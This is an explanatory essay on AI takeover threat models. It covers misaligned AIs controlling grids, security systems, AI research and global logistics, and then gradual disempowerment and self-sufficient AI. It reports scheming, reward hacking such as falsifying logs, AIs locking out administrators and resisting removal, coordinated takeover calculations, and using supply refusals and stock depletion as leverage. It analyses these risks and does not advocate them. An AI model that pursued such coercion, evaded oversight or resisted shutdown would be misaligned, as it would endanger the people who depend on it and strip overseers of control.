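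Keeping a grid down for a week is also much harder than causing a blackout. Once the lights go out, people know that something is wrong. Protective equipment disconnects most machinery before it is damaged, and crews can travel to substations and operate them by hand. These limits are strong today because the crews exist and the protective equipment operates without commands from a central planner. They would be much weaker if utilities dismissed the crews after ten years without trouble, or gave the same AI control of the protective equipment.

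Fear of retaliation might not restrain an AI as it restrains a state, since an AI has no cities to lose. But it would still need the same electricity supply for its own computers, unless they were somewhere else.

An AI that ran the electricity grid would have more leverage than one that ran aviation, because people can't wait out a long blackout as they can a ban on flying. A government might agree to leave it in charge. But the AI would still rely on people to deliver fuel, repair lines and replace transformers, and they could stop cooperating. An AI that controlled only the grid could make its own removal extremely damaging, but that falls well short of taking lasting power over everyone.

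### A scenario in which the grid's AI has the wrong goal

Two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, describe something close to this in *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), a set of short scenarios about near-future AI. Stix and colleagues quote and price several of them. In the electricity scenario, US utilities give increasingly powerful AI systems a lot of control over the grid, and the systems turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. It unfolds like this:

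1. The easy gains run out, and the AIs turn to harsher measures. Blackouts become longer and more frequent.
2. Frightened consumers buy batteries, which increases demand for electricity.
3. The AIs respond by controlling power stations and restricting the production of batteries.
4. By 2028, some of the AIs block human intervention completely.
5. Governments remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services deteriorate without it.

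The third step shows how an AI's scope can spread without new permission. An AI that decides who gets electricity can slow down a battery factory even if it isn't connected to the factory's machines. The last step shows that people can regain control but suffer serious harm in doing so, because by then they depend on the AI.

To price the scenario, Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. That is about 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. They value each lost megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, which gives a range of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion and a midpoint of about $2.26 trillion. (Their appendix gives the lower figure as $0.82 billion, which is a slip.)

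GovAI's scenario implies a much lower cost per megawatt-hour. A hundred million Americans use about 22 million megawatt-hours in a week, so $100 billion in damage works out to roughly $4,500 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the three-month scenario would cost between about $0.4 trillion and $1.1 trillion. Both per-megawatt-hour figures are crude, because a week without any power is quite different from months of partial shortages. Even the lowest total, $0.4 trillion, is many times the cost of any real blackout.

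### Computing and the CrowdStrike failure

The electricity grid increasingly depends on computing, which itself needs electricity. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it is reasonable to expect data centres to approach 10% of US electricity use within this decade. It also predicts that AI will transform how operators run the grid. A failure in either system could therefore make the other harder to restart.

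The clearest example of how quickly a computing failure can spread is the routine update that CrowdStrike, a security company, sent to its Windows customers on 19 July 2024. The update made CrowdStrike's program, which monitors computers for intruders, try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and the computers that loaded the update crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had passed the file because they also contained a mistake.

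The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't stay running long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. It took until 25 July to get about 97% of the affected systems running again, over 100 times as long as the update had been available.

Hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres stopped working properly. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights on the first day, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That loss is above the *Playbook*'s threshold for bounded loss of control, although no one ever lost control of CrowdStrike, which stopped the faulty update quickly.

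A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but the company's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals that many other people relied on. A count of machines is therefore a poor guide to scope. The program also had very broad permissions because it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the entire computer. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages, which limits how many machines a bad one can reach before somebody notices, even if nobody predicted the mistake.

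An AI that managed updates for a large share of the world's computers could cause a similar failure by accident. If the AI was misaligned, the repair might be much harder than in 2024, because the AI could work against the technicians. Kalra and Boudreaux describe this possibility in their other infrastructure scenario, CyberChain Reaction. A security AI locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow "to a crawl". People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

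Stix and colleagues estimate that this scenario would cost $13.3 trillion, about 2,500 times Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. The scenario therefore goes far beyond anything that has happened. Still, the outage supports two of its assumptions: that one supplier can disable many sectors at once, and that recovery can take far longer than the original fault.

### AI research has a narrow task and a wide reach

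An AI research assistant can have a much narrower job than an AI that runs a grid. Its developer may ask it only to write and test code for the next model. The assistant has no link to an aircraft or a power station, but the next model might have links to both. If the assistant gets something wrong in the training code and nobody notices, customers could deploy the flawed model in thousands of places. The assistant's effective scope therefore includes part of its successors' scope.

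CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious as soon as computers crashed, but a flaw in an AI model might stay hidden until a rare situation exposed it. By then, the model might have helped build the next one.

The assistant also works inside the company that makes it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, in which only the developer uses a system. Internal systems may have fewer safeguards and less testing than public ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An internal system might have access to the company's computing clusters, unpublished research and safety mechanisms. If nobody set limits, it could have permission to alter its own oversight or the training of its successors.

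Stix and colleagues acknowledge that when they published their report in April 2025, there was no public evidence of what access internal systems had. Since then, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has described agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It describes models that build and train their successors as a future development.

The main concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors* is a loop in which a developer uses an AI to speed up research, the research produces a better AI, and that AI takes over more of the research. People understand less of each new system because they did less of the work. If an early system is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues a misaligned goal, it could gain influence over later systems before anyone detected the scheming.

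### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

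According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

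It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

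These findings are about speed, and a faster research programme isn't necessarily misaligned. They matter for scope because they show that AI already has a large influence on what its successors can do, so a mistake in that work has larger consequences than a mistake in a side project would.

### Do review, testing and limited compute hold this reach in check?

People have several chances to stop an AI research assistant from installing its preferred successor. When *AI Behind Closed Doors* appeared, the best practice was for a human engineer to review and approve AI-written code. Developers also test new models before releasing them, and managers have to allocate the enormous computing power that a training run needs.

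Human review works best while people can keep up with the changes AI systems make. Suppose 50 engineers can each examine ten changes a day properly. If AI systems begin to produce 5,000 changes a day, the engineers must either skip nine out of ten or give each one a tenth of the attention. (The figures are invented, but Stix and colleagues expect the volume of code to create this pressure.) The company could slow the AI down to match its reviewers, but it would then lose much of the advantage of using it. It could instead have another AI review the changes, which helps only if that AI doesn't share the first system's faults.

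Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

Testing should catch a successor that is generally unreliable, but it gives much less assurance about a scheming model, which would have a reason to behave well during tests.

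A better argument for optimism is that shaping a successor's goals is hard. Human researchers can't reliably give a model the goals they want, even with full control of its training. It should be harder still for a misaligned assistant that has to work covertly and can change only some of the code. Today's systems are therefore fairly unlikely to be able to pass a specific hidden goal down several generations. But an assistant could do a lot of damage without such precise control. For example, it might do poor safety research that leaves people unable to tell whether the next model is aligned. This could happen even if the assistant had no bad goal and was just worse at safety research than at making models more capable.

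In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Limited compute is the most measurable of the three checks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how it holds researchers back. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) In her account, AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. Let gₛ be the original growth rate from algorithms and g꜀ the rate from compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve x times as fast, where:

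x = 2 + g꜀ / gₛ

If the two sources were originally equal, x is 3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, and experimental compute stays on its old path, researchers must work x² times as fast, which is nine times as fast here. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

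In this model, a roughly tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the pace of progress. Limited compute greatly slows progress but doesn't stop it. Under the same simple assumptions, a hundredfold increase in labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast and overall progress about 5.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If researchers couldn't substitute labour for experiments at all, the extra labour would not speed up progress.

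METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so it is hard to tell how much to rely on that finding.

Also, compute limits harm only if people control how the company uses it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study before METR reached a conclusion. Even if progress speeds up less than the labour figures suggest, it could still be too fast for humans to oversee. If progress became 5.5 times as fast, a one-month safety review would have to cover as much change as used to happen in five and a half months.

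## An AI that runs global production and logistics

An AI that ran global production and logistics would decide who got food, medicine and nearly everything else, including the fuel and transformers that an AI running only the electricity grid would still rely on people to bring it.

This AI decides what factories, farms and mines produce, where the goods go and who receives them. Machines or workers carry out its instructions. People still own the factories and ships, vote in elections, and command the police and armies. The AI has no legal authority over anyone, but it controls deliveries that people need every day.

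### How much AI directs now

No AI deployment in late 2026 comes close to this scope, though AI is already common in warehouses. Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce* describes a survey of more than 2,000 professionals in 21 countries that found AI in 60% of warehouses. (Mecalux sells warehouse equipment.) That figure is weak evidence about scope because it doesn't separate AI that gives advice from AI that acts.

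GENESIS, a simulator developed by MIT's logistics centre and Mecalux, only gives advice (MIT CTL, 2026). It tests thousands of scenarios and recommends how much stock each warehouse should hold and when to refill it, but a manager can ignore the recommendation.

Amazon's DeepFleet directs the movements of the company's warehouse robots, whose number passed one million in 2025, and cuts their travel time by about 10%. Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* cites a Wall Street Journal report that robots assist in some way with nearly 75% of Amazon's deliveries. DeepFleet chooses the robots' routes but doesn't decide what Amazon stocks or who receives it.

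Amazon also still relies on about 1.2 million warehouse workers, according to GeekWire's *Amazon's robot workforce hits 1 million*. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* reports that a highly automated site in Louisiana needs 30% more employees in maintenance and engineering roles because of its robots.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024. Most repeat movements that engineers have programmed, and people still decide what the factory makes. Software suggests routes and loading plans for merchant ships, but human crews sail nearly all of them. The International Transport Forum counted about 53 automated container terminals in 2021, with roughly 4% of the world's container terminal capacity. That share has probably grown since.

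Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that most supply chains still need people to interpret what software finds and act on it across disconnected systems. They expect AI agents to cut the time between detecting a problem and responding to it from days to minutes. Metzger works for SAP, which sells software for this purpose, but MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously* reports that the delivery company DHL also sees AI starting to plan, decide and act. Daws (2026), in *Gartner outlines four AI tiers in warehouse automation*, also describes operators moving from software trials to live use.

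The clearest forecast comes from a study covered in Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions* (2026), in which 57% of organisations expected AI to make or execute over a quarter of their operational warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028. Companies often overestimate how fast they will change, and making a quarter of warehouse decisions is still far from controlling world supply.

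### One controller, many copies or many rivals

If AI came to run global production and logistics, a single system might plan everything. Or thousands of companies might each run a copy of the same model, or use different models from rival developers.

A single AI that runs global production and logistics has the job of coordinating ports and factories. If it has a bad goal, it can use all of them to pursue that goal under one plan.

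Separate copies don't automatically share a plan, but they do share their faults. Suppose that 100 regions each have a supply AI with a 1% chance of failing badly in any given year. If the AIs fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If they are identical copies that meet the same conditions, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. The average is one failure a year in both cases, but a region that fails alone can get help from the other 99. (The figures are invented.)

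This is correlated failure, in which systems fail together from a common cause without needing to communicate. It can also be hard to notice because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns, many copies confidently making the same mistake can look just like agreement.

Rival models are less likely to share a fault, but they can still interact badly. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, and exchanges cancelled some of the strangest trades. A failure in physical supply would be harder to undo, because later deliveries can't reverse the harm to patients whose hospital had no insulin for a week.

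### The production web

Rival companies might also lose control of production gradually, without any crash. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story of a "production web", which he and Stuart Russell later revised for their taxonomy, goes roughly like this:

1. Software companies sell AI "management assistants" that recommend profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can run their staff directly.
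2. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, so they either automate or close.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with each other. Eventually they need nothing from any company outside the group.
4. The companies' goals are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their AIs learned by imitating human business leaders. Goods are cheap and plentiful. Boards and regulators can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.
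5. People realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs.
6. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down, because people need them more than the machines do.

Critch tells the story several ways. In one version AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues no matter which companies or AIs carry out each step, so shutting down one of them wouldn't stop it.

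In some versions of the scenario, governments try to intervene. Countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. By the time officials want to shut down the production web, they would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them. Critch and Russell think even the best ending, an organised shutdown, would bring decades of economic hardship and possibly famine.

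The second step is easy to believe, since companies already automate to keep up with competitors. The fourth is much harder to believe. A fully automated company whose AIs do what its owners want would trade just as quickly and still pay its profits to shareholders. Competition favours low costs, but that doesn't explain why a company would stop serving its owners. The scenario requires either misaligned AIs or owners who no longer notice what their companies do.

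The production web would also need to pay for its own growth. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates the technical ability to automate from the point where automation can finance itself. Before that point, automated industry would depend partly on workers' savings, so it would lose investment if workers became poor. Afterwards, this particular reason to keep paying them would disappear.

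### Why separate AIs might turn on people together

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from a similar world but focuses on misalignment. He imagines AI systems that design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any wars. Few people understand the details, so AIs do most of the monitoring of other AIs.

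Christiano thinks that in such a world the AIs could take over if they all tried to. He expects this to be true even if things go well. In his optimistic scenario, people have good reason to believe that the AIs won't try.

The way developers train AIs might lead them to cause such harm. When people don't understand a decision well enough to judge it directly, they judge its results, and training rewards whatever produces good measurements. A supply AI that scores well when few shops report shortages could raise its score by delivering more food or by interfering with the reports. Christiano calls the second approach reward hacking. In the extreme case, the AIs leave people unable to correct the measurements. He also considers scheming AIs, which behave well in training so that nobody changes their goals.

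Punishing small failures might not help. If engineers catch an AI falsifying a log and train it not to, it could learn to be honest or learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to correct it, and Christiano doesn't know which is more likely.

One rogue AI wouldn't usually be a disaster in his scenario, because the others would oppose it or alert people. The danger is that many turn at once. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at G and loses L if the attempt fails. It gains by joining in if:

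p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

The chance that the takeover succeeds, p, depends on how many other AIs join. If being caught would be four times as bad for an AI as success would be good, joining is worthwhile only when p exceeds 80%. Every AI behaves when no others are likely to join, since p is then close to zero, but none has a reason to hold back when nearly all are likely to join and p is close to one. Both situations are stable, though a war or some other shock could move the world from one to the other. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup.

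The AIs could act together without sharing a goal. Each might only want control of its own reward, and all of them could have that at once. Using rival suppliers therefore gives less protection than it seems to if the rivals train their models in similar ways. It still gives some protection, because an AI with a small share of world supply needs many others to join before it can expect to succeed.

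Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of outcomes like these at "tens of percent". If the problem was real, he expected researchers to see clear experimental evidence of it first. In early 2023, when AI controlled much less than it does now, he also thought people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system turned against them at that moment.

### Gradual disempowerment

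People could lose power even if every AI did what its operator asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does all this work, institutions can neglect people and still function.

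A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas have reasons to supply it, and because her own job gives her the money to pay for it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and by Kulveit and colleagues' figures labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does her job and theirs, the coffee may be cheaper to produce, but she no longer has wages to buy it with.

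In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions and directs more of the world's output to its own operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming, because AI companies outbid them for land and energy and suppliers stop making things that only people want.

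Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI profits and gave the money to citizens, this would shift the problem without solving it. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which can't refuse an order out of sympathy with a crowd.

Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose interest in doing so. It overstates the case by saying that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani citizens are generally much better off than that, though they have little say in how their rulers govern. They are a better example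 of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so oil income doesn't always weaken citizens' power.

An AI that runs global production and logistics isn't safe just because it follows instructions. If its instructions are to sell to the highest bidder, and most people have lost their income, it will send them less food, even if it has no hidden goal.

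### Do owners, voters and rivals keep control?

Critics of gradual disempowerment mostly accept that it could concentrate power, but doubt that all humans would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that if nobody earns wages, income goes to the people who own the capital. Governments could tax any AI income at more than 50%. Human customers would still have most of the money, so producers would still make what people wanted. The notes estimate that all humans losing power after developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

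A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by promising to feed people instead of building things for AIs. The commenter wanted a story in which every step is plausible and even the rich end up powerless. A co-author of the paper replied that limits on AI rights would probably be the first safeguard to weaken.

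Legal rights matter because an AI that can own property can also be a customer. In one story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons, then the world's main producers and consumers, and eventually outnumber human voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company for AI agents, offers a more optimistic forecast in which people keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

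*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* says that giving every citizen a loyal AI to warn them and argue for their interests would help a little, but that companies and states also pursue goals and could use AI of their own.

The critics are persuasive about obedient AIs, because it is hard to see why every owner and head of government would let themselves become powerless if they had honest advisers and could prevent it. Everyone else would still be in danger, since a few people who controlled world supply through an obedient AI could use it to do terrible things.

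Their objections are much weaker against a misaligned AI, even according to the notes. Owning a grain terminal doesn't let a shareholder move the grain if the AI won't send ships. A government can still order soldiers to seize the terminal and find people to run it, and customers can switch to a rival supplier that has spare ships and uses a different model. But these measures take time, and people need food in the meantime.

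### When could an AI coerce people without force?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that as livelihoods come to depend on automation, pressing the off switch becomes "more and more prohibitive". Roughly when that happens can be estimated by comparing how long people can live on existing stocks with how long they need to restore supply without the AI. If stocks run out first, the AI can coerce people just by refusing to deliver.

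Stocks last longer if people ration them or can keep some deliveries going by hand:

T = s / (u − m)

Here T is the number of days the stock lasts, s is its size in days of normal use, u is the share of normal use that people need under rationing, and m is the share they can supply without the AI. If m is at least u, the stock never runs out. Otherwise, the AI has leverage when T is less than r, the number of days people need to restore supply.

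Published stock figures vary widely between goods. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that world cereal stocks at the end of a season equal a little over 30% of a year's use, or about 110 days. The International Energy Agency requires members that are net oil importers to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Before a possible no-deal Brexit, the British government asked drug suppliers to hold six weeks of extra stock. Shops often have only a few days' supply of fresh food, so the table uses three days. Another assumption is that people can manage on 70% of their normal food and oil but need all of their medicine.

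| Good | Stock | Lasts with no manual supply | Lasts with half of normal supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food in shops | 3 days | 4 days | 15 days |
| Medicine | 42 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| Imported oil | 90 days | 129 days | 450 days |
| Cereals | 110 days | 157 days | 550 days |

If people could restore supply in ten days, only fresh food would run out, and only if they could deliver nothing by hand. If restoring supply took three months, the medicine would run out too, even with half of normal supply. If it took a year and they could deliver nothing by hand, everything in the table would run out.

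The shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, had to restore its computer systems after malicious software called NotPetya disabled them worldwide on 27 June 2017. Staff at many terminals couldn't tell which container was which. Employees took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp and kept records on paper. According to the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, they handled about 80% of the normal volume while engineers reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. The disruption cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

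In the notation above, m was 0.8 and r was ten days, so the customers' stocks were in little danger. World container traffic fell by only about 4%, because the other shipping lines kept working. Maersk's recovery also depended on luck. Its engineers needed a copy of the data that controlled access to its network, and the only surviving copy was in its Ghana office, which a power cut had taken offline before the software could reach it.

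An AI that ran all of world logistics would be much harder to replace than Maersk's systems were. No competitors would be unaffected, and perhaps few workers would remember how to book a shipment without the AI. Maersk's staff also knew what its systems had done before the failure, and those systems didn't interfere with the repair. Maersk's ten days is therefore closer to the shortest plausible recovery time than to a typical one.

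The stock figures probably also overstate how much people could use. People can use a stock only if they can find it and move it without the AI, so even a country with large grain reserves could run out of food in its shops if it relied on the AI to dispatch all its lorries. By US government estimates, China holds more than half of the world's grain reserves, so many importing countries have far less than 110 days of their own.

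The type of AI system affects how well people could withstand a refusal to deliver. If rival AIs ran separate parts of world supply and only one refused, the others could provide most of what people needed, as other shipping lines did in 2017. With many copies of one model, people would lose that protection if the copies failed together. A single controller could also deliver only to countries that did what it wanted, which would make it harder for governments to refuse its demands together.

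An AI could create this leverage without intending to. Spare stock costs money, and GENESIS already looks for stock levels that minimise cost without causing shortages. If a planning AI set stock this way everywhere and worked reliably for years, managers might see little reason to keep large reserves. The stock calculation would not account for the chance that the AI itself stopped delivering.

The AI's leverage falls short of a takeover because its threat works only until people restore supply. Carrying out the threat might also damage the AI's own supply of power and parts if it still needed human workers. If supply takes 90 days to restore and medicine lasts 42, people face 48 days of shortage. They might accept even a terrible shortage if the alternative was permanent rule by the AI. They might also give in, then spend the next year building reserves and training dispatchers so that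 the same threat would fail. The AI could keep its power only by preventing these preparations, so a demand that people close their emergency depots would be far more dangerous than a demand for money.

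## Whether takeover requires control of physical production

An AI that controlled the world's supply of goods could threaten people with shortages, but if it still needed miners, electricians and chip engineers, those workers could threaten to strike.

How much protection an AI's lack of control over physical production gives depends on the kind of takeover. AI systems might rule people while still needing some of them as workers, they might rule people whose work they no longer needed, or everyone might be dead. An AI could in principle rule through human workers without controlling any robots, but it would need those workers until machines could do all their jobs.

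### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", which people define so loosely that some think we already have it.

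The AIs would have to do roughly the following:

1. Keep the electricity on, and repair or replace everything that wears out.
2. Make more copies of themselves, perhaps at first by rewriting their software so that more copies fit on the same chips.
3. Build new hardware when those savings run out. With today's technology, this means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centres and power stations.
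4. Find substitutes for scarce materials, and cope with pollution, heat and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI's self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI might be able to build power stations with robots at a time when people still build every power station. If everyone then died, the AI would not have the robots, and might not get them in time to keep itself running.

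Cotra doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own production, and AI companies to take over the work of suppliers that move too slowly. This is plausible for software and chip design, but less so for mines and power lines, which need land, permits and years of construction no matter who owns them.

### Would an AI that killed everyone also kill itself?

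Cotra argues that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes the same argument in more detail in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts points out that humanity could lose such a conflict without the AI winning it.

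AI Impacts puts the lifetime of data-centre processors at five to seven years, so the AIs would have to replace 14% to 20% of them every year to keep the same number running. The electricity would probably fail long before the processors did, because power stations need fuel and operators.

A very capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be confident of success without practising first, and that an AI running its own chip factory would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force skilled people to help, but it would need a great many of them, spread across the world.

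A reader of the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but thought the post overstated the difficulties because it never tried to solve them from the AI's side. This criticism is fair, because the post's argument shows that an AI has a reason to wait but not how long it would have to wait.

Whether waiting makes sense also depends on the AI's alternatives. Let s be the chance that the AI could keep itself running if it killed everyone now, and w the chance that it could remain in place until it was self-sufficient and do so then. If all it cares about is surviving to pursue its goal, it should wait as long as:

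w > s

An AI with a 1% chance of surviving alone today and a 50% chance of lasting until it is self-sufficient has an excellent reason to wait. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, w might be close to zero, and even a 1% chance could look attractive. (These figures are invented.)

The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. AI Impacts accepts this, and adds that an AI without them would have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. But people sometimes commit murder-suicide, and an AI could wrongly believe that it was ready to survive without people. Dependence on people makes killing everyone a bad plan for most AIs, but not impossible.

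### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines can do most of the work in an industry and still be unable to run it alone. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives farming as an example. Farmers' yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% if nobody could do any farm work, because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

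She defines three milestones by what happens when people leave:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce anything at all without people, however badly.
- Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would increase output.

Suppose that a region's farms normally produce 100 tonnes of grain, and that people could keep using ordinary tractors if the AIs disappeared. The milestones might look like this (the numbers are invented):

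| Stage | Harvest without people | Harvest without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | 98 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 5 tonnes | 70 tonnes |
| Parity | 45 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 105 tonnes | 30 tonnes |

Chess has already reached supremacy. A person who teams up with a chess program can at best defer to it on every move.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power and everything else needed to build and run AI. She thought in 2026 that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, and wouldn't have been totally shocked if it already had. People might not notice, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just manage it. She guessed that parity would take another couple of years and supremacy up to one year more. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from much less data, so automating production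 would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

She thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on an automated military and AI systems could take over trivially if they wanted to. AI production would reach bare self-sufficiency well before that. The step from research to production is the most doubtful, because better research alone doesn't result in new mines or factories.

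### Hands, repairs and the robots of late 2026

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI will become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Asterisk magazine, 2026). Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

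Lee's scepticism comes partly from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits.

He also doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying. Cotra thinks bad brains hold robots back more than bad bodies do.

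Results from late 2026 favour Cotra's view that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general language model released that September, can specify exactly where a robot should move its gripper. It briefly outranked models built specially for robots on one benchmark (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In November, the robotics company XDOF tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, 30 times each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed on this test before. A better model shouldn't have helped so much if hardware had been the main obstacle.

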